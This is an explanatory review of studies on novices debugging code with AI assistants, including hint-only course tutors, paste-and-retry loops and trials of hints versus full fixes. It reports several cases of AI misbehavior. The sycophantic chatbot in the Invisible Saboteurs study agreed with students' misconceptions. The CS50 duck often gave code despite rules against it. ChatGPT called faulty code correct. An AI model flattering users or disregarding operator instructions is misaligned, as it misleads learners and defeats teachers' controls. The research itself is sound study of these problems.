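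When an error stops the program, novices will often do better by provisionally accepting the model's answer and testing it than by trusting it blindly or reading it carefully. The advantage is smaller for logic errors, and the explanation may be wrong even if the program runs successfully.

A student who sees an answer fail may still learn nothing from it. In *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?*, Rahe and Maalej (2025) gave 37 students in a first-semester Java course an exercise that their chatbot, based on GPT-3.5, could not solve directly. The students had to find which method in a Java class failed to handle a missing object, then write code that made that method crash.

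Most of the 23 students who used the chatbot eventually asked it for a complete solution. Many submitted its wrong code, pasted the resulting error message back into the chat and asked for another version. When the chatbot had generated code between two submissions, the later submission resembled that code more than it resembled the earlier one in 62% of cases. Students who worked without the chatbot tended to improve their programs step by step.

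By the definition above, these students caught the errors, because the automatic checks flagged them. Yet they went straight back to the source of the errors for the next attempt. The exercise required them to read the class and work out which method was at fault, and a failed run didn't do that for them.

### Why some students catch so many more errors

The studies gave students different things to do, and the rates differ accordingly:

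| Study | What participants were doing | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitts and colleagues (2026) | Working out what code prints | 86% | 2% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Answering quiz questions in several subjects | 54% | 38% |
| Kabir and colleagues | Rating answers, with the option of running code | 39% | Not reported |
| Deutsch and Oca | Deciding whether physics answers were right | 8% | 21% |

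People caught more errors when their task was to judge answers. Deutsch and Oca asked students only whether each solution was correct. The Florida students needed an output, which the chatbot supplied, and checking it meant doing the problem they had hoped to avoid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment that fits this explanation, in which 2,784 people labeled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favorably.

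The engineering students could tell right answers from wrong ones, rejecting 92% of the wrong answers and 21% of the right ones. The Florida students rejected 14% of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones. Being asked to judge may have made the engineering students more suspicious of every answer, but suspicion alone would have led them to reject right and wrong answers at similar rates.

Knowledge of the subject probably accounts for much of that ability. The engineering students were judging answers to basic conceptual questions in subjects they had studied. Zi and colleagues also told their students to expect mistakes, but those students often couldn't read the code well enough to find them. Within individual studies, the evidence that expertise helps is weaker. Neither the larger Florida study nor Kabir and colleagues found that people who rated their own knowledge higher did better.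 Self-ratings are a crude measure, though, and students on similar courses may not differ enough in skill for the effect to show.

Being able to test an answer helps only people who know what to test. Kabir and colleagues' participants could run code but still missed 39% of the errors. Most of Li and colleagues' learners struggled to detect errors even with reading materials and the internet. Kabir and colleagues had no comparison group without these resources, so their study can't show how much the resources helped.

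*Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025) reports an experiment with 173 programmers in which including AI-written comments affected how much of the AI's code people adopted, regardless of their expertise. Comments may make code easier to check, but they can also make wrong code seem carefully thought out.

A wrong explanation is perhaps hardest to reject when it agrees with what the student already thinks. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025) studied this with 24 students who knew the basic terms of machine learning but were not fluent in it. Each student debugged two programs with four planted faults apiece, using a different chatbot for each program. One chatbot corrected the student's misconceptions. The other was sycophantic, agreeing with the student even when the student was wrong.

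With the sycophantic chatbot, students corrected fewer of their false beliefs, spent more time on unhelpful advice and ended up with significantly worse programs. They could run their code and see its scores, but they couldn't tell from a poor score which of their beliefs was false. They rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference between them. A beginner who asks "Is it the indentation?" invites the same kind of agreement and has even less knowledge to judge it by.

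## Observations of students debugging with AI help

Rahe and Maalej's students could choose when to ask the chatbot and what to do with its reply. Other researchers have studied this kind of free use by watching students work, collecting their chatbot conversations, interviewing them or giving them a questionnaire. These methods don't involve assigning students to different kinds of help, so they can't establish that the help caused what followed. But they can reveal behavior that an average repair time doesn't show, such as a student asking the same question four times.

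### Twenty-one novices and one problem

In *The Widening Gap*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) watched 21 students from a CS1 course at a small American university. The students had 35 minutes to write a C++ program that would read numbers until the user typed zero, then report whether more of them were positive or negative. They could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types. They thought aloud while an eye tracker recorded where they looked, and the researchers interviewed them afterward.

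Twenty of the 21 students finished, but the researchers found that ten students, including the one who ran out of time, had trouble keeping track of the problem or of their own progress. These ten took an average of 23 minutes, compared with 12 minutes for the other eleven.

Most of the ten students seemed to think they understood more than they did. One claimed to use ChatGPT "more like a personal tutor than an answer solver" and asked it for instructions without the full answer. ChatGPT gave six steps, followed by code. The student read the first step, scrolled down and copied the code, and later had to ask the researcher how a loop stops.

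In an earlier study with the same problem and no AI, 11 of 31 students failed to finish in time, and all 11 knew it. In the 2024 study, nine of the ten struggling students ended up with a program that passed every test. Finishing a program used to give beginners some evidence that they had understood the problem, and AI help weakens that evidence.

Prather and colleagues doubt that the nine students would have finished without AI, but they had no comparison group to test this. They inferred overconfidence by comparing students' statements with their actions. Because they did not test understanding, they could not measure how overconfident the students were.

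The more successful students usually knew what they wanted before the AI suggested anything. One named three variables, checked Copilot's suggested loop against the problem description, accepted it and finished in five minutes. Another ignored nine out of ten suggestions and finished in under seven minutes.

On average, the struggling students accepted a larger share of Copilot's suggestions. The paper reports 34.1% for them and 24.5% for the others, but it apparently counts the student who failed among those without difficulties. If that student is counted as struggling, the paper's figures for individual students average 32.5% and 25.1%. The student who finished in five minutes accepted 33%, so a high acceptance rate is not in itself a sign of overreliance.

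Students with lower course grades took longer (a correlation of −0.73) and had more of the difficulties that the researchers linked to AI (−0.50). Longer sessions gave the observers more time to notice difficulties, which may have strengthened the second correlation.

### The paste-and-retry loop

Several of these sessions included the cycle that Rahe and Maalej saw in their Java course:

1. The student pastes an error message or faulty code into the chat and asks what is wrong.
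2. The student applies the answer without working out why it should help.
3. The program produces a new error or another wrong result.
4. The student pastes that in and starts again.

Asking an AI for help with an error is common and often sensible. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026) examines cybersecurity students' conversations with an AI tutor. In nearly a quarter of their queries, students wanted help with a problem in their code, and they typically pasted in the error message. The problem is that a student who learns nothing from one answer can't ask a better question next time.

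Prather and colleagues observed one student who resolved an error after two exchanges with ChatGPT. While tidying the code, the student had deleted the `if` from an `else if` but left the condition. The compiler gave a misleading error about a missing semicolon before a curly brace. The student pasted only that message into ChatGPT, which suggested a semicolon in another wrong place. When the student also pasted in the code, ChatGPT identified the real mistake.

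Another student repeatedly asked ChatGPT for help with a logic error. The program miscounted because its counters had no starting values, but ChatGPT directed the student to the lines that updated them. It next recommended a change that would have brought back an earlier mistake, then said the code looked correct. ChatGPT mentioned the starting values only after the student objected that the program still wasn't counting negative numbers.

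A third student copied a complete program from ChatGPT but forgot to recompile. The computer ran the old version, which got stuck in the same infinite loop, so the student had not actually tested the new code. The student went back to ChatGPT, received the same code and compared the two copies, looking for a difference.

The loop can also continue because the student is solving the wrong problem. One student wrote a program to count even and odd numbers, then gave ChatGPT the code and the expected results. ChatGPT pointed out variables without starting values, which was a fault but not the main one. After rereading the assignment and noticing the mistake, the student finished within three minutes.

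### Accepting answers they could not follow

More advanced students describe the same loop. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 third-year students at the University of Victoria in Canada as they built web applications in teams over a semester. Their instructors encouraged them to use AI, and 20 of the students had no experience of web development. The researchers surveyed the class and held four group interviews with members of eight teams after the project.

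One student said that when debugging with AI, "you make a change, and then you get a new error", without knowing whether this is progress. Another recalled that a series of bad answers left the team with a much bigger problem than it had started with.

The moderator asked one group what they did when they couldn't check the information AI gave them. One student said they would "try to keep going", another answered "Cross your fingers", and four others nodded.

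Some students checked one model's answers by asking another model. One student, who was short of time, found that the two models gave similar answers. Such agreement is weak evidence that the answers are correct, especially if a student gives both models the same incomplete description of the problem.

Another student succeeded by switching models. The first model kept proposing wrong fixes for a time value in the wrong format, while the second immediately explained the cause. Cassee and colleagues conclude that the student's understanding did not improve, although a short, correct explanation may have taught the student something.

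In a long project, reliance on AI can sustain itself even if the students' skills don't decline. A team that accepts code it can't understand has more unfamiliar code to debug the next week, which gives it more reason to ask AI again. One student remembered technical debt (shortcuts in the code that make later work harder) building up as AI added "a fix on top of a fix".

Some students came to rely less on AI. After one team's project failed badly just before the first deadline, its members spent three hours together watching tutorials on their software framework, then used AI more sparingly. Others attributed the change to a lighter workload, or to a lecture and lab on working with AI in small, checkable steps. One student still relied heavily on AI but felt more in control after keeping each chat to a single problem.

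These accounts show how students understood their own behavior, which logs don't record. But the students were recalling a finished project in front of their teammates, and the researchers had left out teams with serious conflicts. Cassee and colleagues interpreted students as having given up judging the AI's work, but they did not ask the groups about this or count how many students had done so. The interviews therefore show that the loop happens but not how common it is.

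### Records of ordinary coursework

Chat logs cover more students over longer periods. *Scaffolding Metacognition in Programming Education* draws on 10,632 exchanges collected from 248 students in a beginners' Python course between 2023 and 2025. Automatic logs like these don't depend on students' memory or on what they are willing to admit. But they omit questions students asked other chatbots, and on their own they don't show whether a student understood the answer.

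Much debugging may happen outside the chat. Yang, Zhao and colleagues studied 20 introductory programming students at three points in time in *Debugging with an AI Tutor* (2024). The students had a chatbot designed for teaching but did not treat it as their main source of debugging help, and the researchers observed unproductive ways of using it. Reliance also doesn't always grow over time. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Introductory Computer Science Education* (2024), a semester-long field study, students agreed less with an AI tutor's suggestions as the course went on and increasingly preferred human teaching assistants.

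In *Who Is Doing the Thinking?*, Shakiba and Chaffey (2026) classified 962 prompts from 105 first-year students at the University of Sydney to find out how much of the thinking the students handed over to AI. Their software engineering course assumed no programming experience and used tools that require little conventional code. The students recorded their AI conversations in ungraded journals over ten weeks.

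The researchers sorted the prompts into six levels by what the student contributed. In 15.8% of prompts, the lowest level, students passed on a task without adding anything of their own. The paper describes the other 84.2% as showing some contribution, but these include simple factual questions, which made up 25.1% of all prompts.

The classification is poorly suited to detecting the paste-and-retry loop. A bare "fix it" ranks at the lowest level, but an error from the student's own system with a question about it ranks at the second highest. Because the researchers classified each prompt separately, a student who pasted five errors in a row and asked about each could score highly every time.

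Students simply delegated the task in 19.8% of prompts in weeks with a deadline or quiz and 13.3% in other weeks. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for some students writing many more prompts than others. Among the 27 students who kept journals most regularly, 12 delegated more in deadline weeks, eight delegated less and seven showed no change.

Shakiba and Chaffey conclude that deadlines explain little. After adjustment, they estimate that the odds of delegation were 1.28 times as high in deadline weeks as in other weeks, with a plausible range of 0.93 to 1.75. That range includes both no effect and a substantial one. A week is also a crude measure of time pressure, since it combines prompts written an hour before a deadline with prompts written days earlier.

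The Victoria students, by contrast, often blamed deadlines for their reliance on AI. They may have been right about their own project, where the pressure lasted for weeks, or they may have found it easier to cite a lack of time than a lack of knowledge.

The same student often behaved differently from one prompt to the next. Among the 27 regular journal keepers, 68% of the variation in level was within students and 32% was between them, so it is misleading to divide a class into students who delegate and students who think. But prompts vary with the task, so the 68% doesn't show that lasting differences between students are unimportant.

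The journals contain less about wrong answers. *Beyond Correctness* (Shakiba and Chaffey, 2026) used the same conversations to examine 172 times students reported stepping in to deal with a flawed output. About 74% involved an output that didn't suit the task, for example because it was too generic, and 17% involved an error.

Errors may have been more common than those figures show, because students had to describe what they did only if they had rated the output as flawed, so unnoticed errors would not appear. Students also chose which conversations to record, and may have left out the ones in which they did the least. Self-reports can be wrong even when students have nothing to hide. One participant in the study by Prather and colleagues denied using Copilot, although the recording showed the student typing out its suggestions.

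### A survey of trust and routine use

Repeated use of AI might also change how students approach their work in general. For *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities. They asked about students' trust in generative AI, their routine use of it, and three habits: reflecting on their own understanding, wanting to know why something works, and thinking critically.

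Students who trusted AI more used it more, and those who used it more reported less reflection, less critical thinking and less need to understand. An increase of one standard deviation in reported use was associated with scores 0.66 standard deviations lower on reflection, 0.41 lower on critical thinking and 0.21 lower on the need to understand.

Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that routine use weakens students' habits, which then leads to more use, but they surveyed students only once and so cannot establish which came first. Students who already dislike reflecting on their work may turn to AI to avoid doing so. A third factor, such as a heavy workload or lack of interest in a required course, could also produce both heavy use and low engagement. The researchers assumed in their statistical model that use affects habits, so the strength of the link is not evidence for that direction. They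 acknowledge that their results are associations and recommend following students over time.

The answers are also self-assessments. In Victoria, nearly everyone reported on the questionnaires that AI saved time or helped the team reach its goals, and their answers showed little of the trouble that came up in the interviews. Students who have stopped reflecting may not notice, while those who reflect a great deal may judge their own habits more harshly.

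### Who gets stuck in the loop

Knowing the particular technology seems to help students avoid the loop. One Victoria student who had used the same programming tools in a work placement reviewed all the AI's code and could debug it. Another gave AI only tasks they already knew how to do. *The Effects of Generative AI on Computing Students' Help-Seeking Preferences* (2024) similarly found that students who could assess the AI's answers and fit them into their own problem-solving appeared to benefit most.

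General confidence in programming protects students less reliably. Almost all the Victoria students began the course confident in their programming, but many were unprepared for web development. Students who fell into the loop did not always stay in it. The student who described making a change and getting a new error also described examining failed answers, working out what was missing and rewriting the prompt.

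Two findings about confidence appear to conflict, but both could be right. Prather and colleagues found more difficulties among students with little confidence in their ability to do well in the course. Choudhuri and colleagues found that students who were confident with computers, comfortable with risk and enthusiastic about technology were more prone to disengage. The same student may enjoy trying new software and use AI constantly, yet doubt that they can write a loop.

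Prather and colleagues cite research by Margulieux and colleagues in which students who used AI more tended to have lower grades, less confidence and a greater fear of failure. Stronger students used it less and turned to it later in solving a problem. Weaker students may rely on AI more because they get stuck and need help more often, so this pattern could appear even if the help does them no harm.

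But low grades may also result from earlier reliance. The students in *The Widening Gap* had used Copilot in class since the first day, so their grades did not measure their ability before AI. A student who let Copilot write the first few exercises might have learned less, earned lower grades and then needed more help in the lab. The withdrawal tests suggest that this can happen when a chatbot writes the program, but they provide much less evidence that explanations of errors cause harm.

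Researchers can investigate whether reliance on AI causes weak skills or follows from them by changing how students use it. In *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming*, Valle Torre, Specht and Oertel (2026) reduced high-school students' requests for ready-made solutions, but exam grades did not improve significantly. The researchers suggest that better habits of asking for help may not be enough to overcome gaps in basic knowledge. This result is consistent with weakness often coming before reliance, although one set of exam grades could also have missed a small or slow improvement.

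## Hints compared with full fixes

Most of the students in the paste-and-retry loop were using tools that would write a whole program on request. Many courses now offer an assistant that explains errors but is not supposed to provide the corrected code. Teachers hope that students will learn more if they finish the repair themselves. Whether they do depends on how much work the help leaves them and whether a beginner can do it.

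### Five kinds of help for one faulty loop

Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails*, gave students in an introductory course a C function that should report whether a list contains any value twice. It compares pairs of values, using one loop inside another. Written out, the function's core might look like this:

```c
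for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
    for (int j = i; j < n; j++)
        if (a[i] == a[j])
            return true;
return false;
```

At the start, `i` and `j` are both 0, so the program compares the first value with itself, finds a match and returns `true`. Because of this logic error, it reports a repeat in every list that isn't empty. A teacher or a language model could help in at least five ways:

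| Kind of help | What the student might read | Work left to the student |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Which two values does the program compare first?" | Trace the loops, notice the problem, then devise and type a repair |
| Location | "Look at where the inner loop starts." | Work out what is wrong there and repair it |
| Concept | "A value always equals itself, so compare it only with other values." | Find where the program breaks this rule and repair it |
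| Described repair | "Start `j` one position after `i`." | Turn the sentence into code |
| Corrected code | `for (int j = i + 1; j < n; j++)` | Copy the line |

If a hint gives the location of a fault, the student still has to diagnose it, whereas a hint that names the concept involved leaves the student to find the fault. Finding it is easy in five lines of code, so naming the concept gives more away. In a 200-line program, the location may help more.

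A hint is any help that stops short of corrected code, so only the last row is a full fix. But most of the debugging is done by the fourth row, where the student only has to type `+ 1`. The GPT-4 hints in the C# course were often like this, so a rule against showing code doesn't ensure that students do any of the thinking.

### How course assistants withhold code

The simplest guardrail is an instruction to the model. CS50, Harvard's introductory course, has an assistant that plays a rubber duck, a reference to programmers' habit of explaining a bug aloud to a toy. Its instructions include "Do not provide full answers to problem sets" (Malan, Liu and Zhao, 2025, *CS50 Educator Workshop*). Under the course's policy, using other chatbots that suggest code is cheating, but using the duck is allowed.

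The duck also limits how often students can ask questions. Each student starts with ten "hearts", uses one per question and regains one every three minutes. In *Teaching CS50 with AI*, Liu, Zenke and colleagues explain that the limit saves money and should encourage students to think before they ask. Some students wanted a looser limit.

The duck is by far the most widely used of these assistants. About 70 summer students tried it in 2023. By mid-November 2024, roughly 211,000 people had sent it 10 million queries, mostly through the free online version of the course. The totals reported at the 2025 workshop were 317,000 users and 15 million prompts.

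CodeHelp, a web tool for programming classes, adds a second model to clean up after the first. Liffiton, Savelka and colleagues (2023), in *CodeHelp*, found that GPT-3.5 seemed strongly inclined to supply a complete solution even when the prompt forbade it. They therefore divided the job:

1. One prompt checks whether the student has supplied enough information and, if not, asks for more.
2. Another prompt asks for an explanation without example code. The model writes two answers, and the software prefers one with no block of code and no terms that the instructor has banned.
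3. If the chosen answer still contains a block of code, a different model rewrites it in words.

CodeHelp rewrites a response instead of just deleting its code because deletion would leave sentences that refer to something missing. Instructors can also ban specific terms, since an assistant can't infer from a student's program which methods the instructor wants students to avoid. For example, an instructor who wants students to add up a list with a loop can stop CodeHelp from recommending Python's built-in `sum()`.

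In a course of 52 students, 49 used CodeHelp at least once and about half used it in any given week. Seven sent more than 100 queries, and one of them sent over 600. Of the 45 who answered a survey, 80% agreed that it helped them complete their work and 63% agreed that it helped them learn the material.

CodeAid, from the University of Toronto, gives students pseudocode, an outline of a program in something close to ordinary language, instead of code. The model first writes real code, which the student never sees, and a second request turns that code into pseudocode with a comment on each line (Kazemitabaar, Henley and colleagues, *CodeAid*, 2024). When a student asks for help with a bug, CodeAid produces a corrected program without showing it, compares it with the student's version and highlights the lines that need to change.

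The researchers offered CodeAid to about 700 students in a C course. These students had already studied Python and Java, so they were new to C but not to programming. Over 12 weeks, 372 of them asked 8,132 questions and another 1,986 follow-ups.

Debugging was CodeAid's weakest function. The researchers judged 91% of its answers to general questions correct. When students asked it to fix code, only 63% of its answers were judged correct, and only 42% were judged both correct and helpful. Students rated the debugging function 2.67 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.04 for general questions. The debugging rating fell further after an update added a newer model and the highlighted lines, although the assignments were also getting harder by then.

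### Where the solutions get through

Instructions alone often fail to stop a model from giving students code. Liu, Zhao and colleagues, in *Improving AI in CS50*, searched 10 million of the duck's messages and found blocks of code in 22% of its replies and 48% of its conversations. The share of replies with code rose from 20% to 25% when the course moved from GPT-4 to the newer GPT-4o, so the better model did not follow the instructions more closely. The team blames "instruction dilution", meaning that a model given a long list of rules fails to follow some of them.

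A block of code doesn't always give away the answer, since it may only show how a command works or repeat the student's own line. The count also leaves out solutions described in words. It is therefore a rough guide to how often the duck broke its rules, but it doesn't measure how many answers the duck gave away.

CodeHelp's second model filters out blocks of code but not short pieces within a sentence. In one example from the paper, a student's function tries to delete a letter from a word with `word.remove(character)`, which Python doesn't allow for text. CodeHelp explains the error and recommends `word.replace(character, '')`, a complete fix that the student can copy.

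Removing the code from an answer can also hide a mistake. Another student wanted a `while` loop that would print a string backwards. CodeHelp suggested counting down from the string's length to 0 and using each number as a position in the string. "Hello World" has 11 characters, but Python numbers them from 0 to 10, so a loop that starts at position 11 crashes. The answer also recommended `range()`, which normally goes with a `for` loop. The student could have run code from CodeHelp and seen it fail, but with only a description, they have to write the code themselves and may blame their own version for the crash.

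CodeAid never displayed a corrected program when students asked it to fix one, and only 2% of the replies the researchers checked contained a short solution in code. But when students used its function for help with writing code, 53% of the sampled answers gave the exact solution in pseudocode. One of the eight teachers interviewed about CodeAid worried that this would reveal too much in advanced courses, where the algorithm is the hard part. A beginner still struggling with syntax might have plenty of work left in turning the pseudocode into code.

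DCC Sidekick, a later tool from the team behind the University of New South Wales's C compiler, also uses a second model to rewrite replies that contain blocks of code, according to *Scaling CS1 Support with Compiler-Integrated Conversational AI* (2024). The tool reminds students who use it heavily that they won't have it in the final exam.

### Iris, ChatGPT and no AI

The most direct test of a guarded programming assistant comes from the Technical University of Munich (TUM). *Iris* (Bassner, Frankford and Krusche, 2024) introduced a chat tutor that can see the student's exercise and offers subtle hints or counter-questions instead of complete solutions. In a randomized trial published in 2026, Bassner and a larger team compared the tutor with ChatGPT in a CS1 course.

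Students had 90 minutes to write a program that adds up numbers in several threads, or strands of work that run at the same time. Some had Iris, some had ChatGPT, and the rest had ordinary web resources but no AI. The group averages come from TUM's *Study Results*:

| Measure | ChatGPT (88 students) | Iris (91 students) | No AI (96 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise score | 71.8% | 57.5% | 29.9% |
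| Frustration (higher is worse) | 3.13 | 3.21 | 4.09 |
| Intrinsic motivation (higher is better) | 2.64 | 2.82 | 2.42 |

Students using ChatGPT produced the best programs, followed by those using Iris, and all the differences in score were statistically significant. Both tools reduced frustration by about the same amount. TUM's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026) adds that students with AI reported a lower mental load.

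All three groups improved between a knowledge test before the exercise and another after it, and they did not differ significantly in how much they improved or in how well they understood code. Students with no AI apparently learned about as much as the others, even though they wrote far worse programs and were more frustrated.

Students rated ChatGPT as easier to use and more helpful than Iris, but the tests did not show that they learned less with it. The university's summary therefore overstates the case against ChatGPT when it describes a "comfort trap", in which smooth progress hides weaker engagement and less learning.

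The claim that only Iris raised motivation is also weak, and the data don't establish that hints motivate students more than solutions do. Iris users were significantly more motivated than students without AI, and the same comparison for ChatGPT users fell just short of significance. The two AI groups did not differ significantly from each other.

Access to full solutions from ChatGPT evidently wasn't enough to raise every student's score, either. The project's page says that ChatGPT compressed scores toward the top, but scores varied slightly more with ChatGPT than with Iris. An average of 72% with such a wide spread means that many students got nearly everything right while a sizable minority got very little right.

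Two features of the trial weaken its finding on learning. The researchers dropped 177 of the original 452 participants for data quality reasons, which could have made the groups less comparable. With about 90 students per group, they could also have missed a modest difference. A smaller trial from the same project, in which 33 students wrote a text-compression step in Java, also found no significant difference in learning, but it could have detected only a very large one.

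A hint-giving tutor doesn't necessarily prevent dependence. In an earlier survey of 121 students who had each sent Iris at least ten messages, 43% said solving exercises without it would be challenging.

### The school mathematics trial

The best-known evidence for hints comes from outside programming. In the autumn of 2023, Bastani and colleagues ran a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey, described in PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. The students practiced in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. One group used textbooks and notes, a second also had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and a third had a version designed to give hints without the answer.

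Both chatbots improved the students' practice work. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the open chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only textbooks. Students who had used the hint-giving chatbot largely avoided this loss, but they did no better than the textbook group.

Bastani and colleagues gave the hint-giving chatbot the correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes. The open version had neither and often got problems wrong. Some of the hint-giving version's advantage may therefore have come from more accurate help rather than from withholding answers.

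In both trials, hints led to better practice work but no more learning than working without AI. The open chatbot harmed learning in Turkey but not detectably in Munich, possibly because the tests differed. The Turkish exam covered the kind of problem students had just practiced, while the Munich team reports results for knowledge and for understanding code, not for writing another program alone. A student who had ChatGPT write the code for threads might answer questions about threads well enough but still be unable to write that code.

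The difficulty of the task may matter too. The Munich students without AI averaged only 30%, so many of them probably spent much of the session stuck. They would have lost less useful practice by handing that work to ChatGPT than by skipping mathematics problems they could nearly solve.

### Choosing explanations over solutions

Students with an open chatbot can still ask it for explanations, as the more successful developers in Anthropic's trial did. Lex's *AI Meets the Classroom* summarizes one observational study and two experiments by Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting on people learning to code. Asking for explanations improved students' understanding of a topic, whereas asking for solutions impaired it. But the explanations did not improve learning overall, probably because students who asked for them got through fewer topics.

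Letting students copy and paste tripled their requests for solutions but did not increase their requests for explanations. A course may therefore be able to change what students ask for by making them type, without restricting the model.

*AI literacy over tool design* (2026) reports a seven-week pilot with 33 students in a master's course. It compares 17 students who could use any AI tools they liked with 16 who had a coach that gave increasingly specific hints and no code. The coach also came with a limit of 25 hints and 15 minutes of AI use per session, a written reflection, and a rule that students label any code from AI. These extra conditions make it hard to isolate the effect of the hints, since any difference between the groups could just as easily come from the time limit.

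### How much a hint should reveal

Instead of choosing one kind of help for everyone, a tool can offer several and let the student move from one to the next. Heickal and Lan, in *Generating Feedback-Ladders for Logical Errors in Programming using Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to write five levels of feedback at once for a faulty program:

- **Level 0:** whether the program is right or wrong
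- **Level 1:** a test case that it fails
- **Level 2:** the idea behind the mistake, with no suggested change
- **Level 3:** the lines to look at
- **Level 4:** the edits that would repair it

A teacher could start with a low level of feedback and move up a level whenever the student remained stuck. But GPT-4 had trouble keeping the levels distinct. In the paper's example, a Java function should add two numbers but return 20 whenever the sum is between 10 and 19. The student's condition is true only if the sum is at most 10 and also at least 20, which is impossible. The level 2 feedback should not have suggested any change, but it included what the condition should be. The student would then have little reason to go on to level 3. At level 4, GPT-4 often printed a whole program when it should have shown only the edits.

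Ten students, instructors and researchers rated the feedback on 15 programs. They generally thought the lower levels matched their definitions better and would be more effective. They also rated the feedback worse when the program was nearly right, because the remaining mistake was harder to find. The raters often disagreed, and no student used the ladder to repair a program, so the study doesn't show which level works best. Heickal and Lan assume students learn less as feedback becomes more specific, but they did not measure learning.

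That assumption fails when a student can't use the vaguer feedback. Xiao and colleagues watched 12 novices use a tool that offered four levels of hints, from general advice to code with comments. The general hints alone could be useless or misleading, especially when students needed help with the next step or with syntax, and adding code examples helped. In a review that includes this study, Brown and colleagues note that students found some of the higher-level hints vague and confusing. They also cite work from before language models in which students had difficulty using vague hints.

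For the faulty loop, the hint "Think about what your loops compare" is useful to a student who can trace two loops by hand. But a student who doesn't know that the inner loop starts again for each value of `i` can think about it for an hour without finding the error, because the hint leaves them to work out the part they don't understand.

A hint that only gives a location can also be too vague. In *Enhancing Debugging Skills with AI-Powered Assistance*, Artser, Karol and colleagues (2026) built a tool that marks lines with breakpoints, where the program pauses so that the student can inspect its variables. Like CodeAid, it produces a corrected program, hidden from the student, to find the right lines. Five students who tried a prototype said in interviews that comments such as "Check if this value is correct" were not enough. The developers added detail and tested the tool with 20 students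 in a 90-minute class, but only eight used it. Some students wanted it to provide the corrected code.

Experienced teaching staff don't agree on how direct help should be either. The CS50 team wrote new instructions for the duck to ask leading questions instead of diagnosing errors, then asked 29 current and former teaching fellows to compare the resulting answers with the old ones. For debugging questions, the fellows preferred the old, more direct answers 53% of the time and the new ones 46%. Fellows with at least two semesters of experience leaned the other way, preferring the new answers by 52% to 46%. They favored the new answers more clearly, by 53% to 40%, when a student had asked about an error message.

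The team had more success with examples than with rules. Malan and colleagues report that when the team showed the model four sample conversations, or trained a smaller model on 50 of them, staff preferred the results to the original duck's responses 60% of the time. These preferences are teachers' opinions and don't measure what helps students.

### Testing a hint on a simulated student

A hint that points to the wrong line is worse than no hint, and a student who can't find the bug is unlikely to notice the mistake. Phung and colleagues developed a way to check hints automatically before anyone sees them. Heickal and Lan describe the first part of the method, in which GPT-4 receives the faulty program, a test it fails, and a repaired version. GPT-4 then writes a detailed explanation and a one-sentence hint.

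GPT-3.5, a weaker model, then simulates the student by trying several times to repair the program, both with and without the explanation. If the explanation helps it succeed often enough, the system shows the hint to the real student. Otherwise, the system treats the explanation as faulty and withholds the hint.

Filtering hints this way raises precision, the share of displayed hints that are good, but leaves some students without a hint. Suppose that GPT-4 writes 100 hints, of which 70 are good, and the simulated student approves 60 of the good ones and five of the bad ones. Precision rises from 70% to 92%, but 35 students get no hint, including ten who would have received a good one. Whether that is a fair trade depends on what those students do next. In a staffed lab they can ask a teacher, but a student working alone may paste the program into ChatGPT.

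The simulated student is also a limited stand-in for a beginner. It was trained on enormous amounts of code, so it may correctly interpret a term that would confuse someone in the third week of a course. It does best with the most explicit text, so Phung and colleagues test it on the full explanation but show real students only the short hint. The check can therefore catch a wrong diagnosis, but it can't show whether a real student will understand the hint.

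### The case for showing the fix

Beginners often learn more from studying a solved problem, called a worked example, than from struggling with an unsolved one. Sweller and Cooper found this with algebra in 1985, and later research found that the advantage shrinks or reverses as learners gain skill. Heickal and Lan similarly expect the edits in their ladder to teach most students very little but to help absolute beginners.

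In the usual experiment on worked examples, people study a solution and then solve a similar problem themselves. A full fix to a student's own program works differently, because the student has usually finished the assignment once they receive it and has no reason to study the fix. To add the practice problem, a course could show the corrected loop and then ask the student to find the same mistake in another program, such as one that counts matching pairs.

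Without a follow-up task, many students remember little of the code they are given. Two days after Bergh and Vassar's experiment, 41% of the ChatGPT group could not recall a single line of the programs they had submitted, compared with 4% of the group without AI.

Full code may improve morale. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), novices who could have the Codex model write Python for them were more eager to continue programming afterward than those who couldn't. They also reported slightly less stress, though that difference was borderline. Liffiton and colleagues report that students using this system submitted the AI's code unchanged 49% of the time. Yet in their review, Brown and colleagues report no significant effect on learning.

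The practical argument for full fixes is that students can get them anyway. The Toronto course allowed CodeAid and banned ChatGPT for coursework, but in an anonymous survey of 200 students, 57% said they had used ChatGPT, including 19% who had never used CodeAid. Teachers can't see those conversations, and a public chatbot has no guardrails for a particular course. An assistant that withholds full fixes may therefore serve mainly the students who least need that restriction.

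Several teachers interviewed about CodeAid suggested showing students the code after repeated failed attempts, perhaps after deducting some points. Another wanted the assistant to follow the same rule as a human tutor and never show the solution.

Kapoor and colleagues tried an optional guardrail. Their assistant gave explanations without code, but after starting a conversation, students could press a "See Solution" button for an unrestricted answer. Half of the 885 participating students never pressed it, even though the course had told them they could. Only 17% asked for the solution to the faulty loop, compared with 38% for another debugging task and 39% for a task that required writing code. The loop needs a very small repair, so more students may have found it themselves or managed with a hint.

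The 14% of students who asked for all three solutions averaged 66 on supervised paper exams, while those who asked for none averaged 73. Students who asked for one or two averaged 72 and 73, so occasional use was not associated with lower marks. Those who asked for all three may already have been struggling. Students' reasons for asking included needing help, curiosity, poor self-control and time pressure. But those who started on the last day were no more likely to ask for a solution than most of those who started earlier in the week.

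## Ways to get novices to check what the AI says

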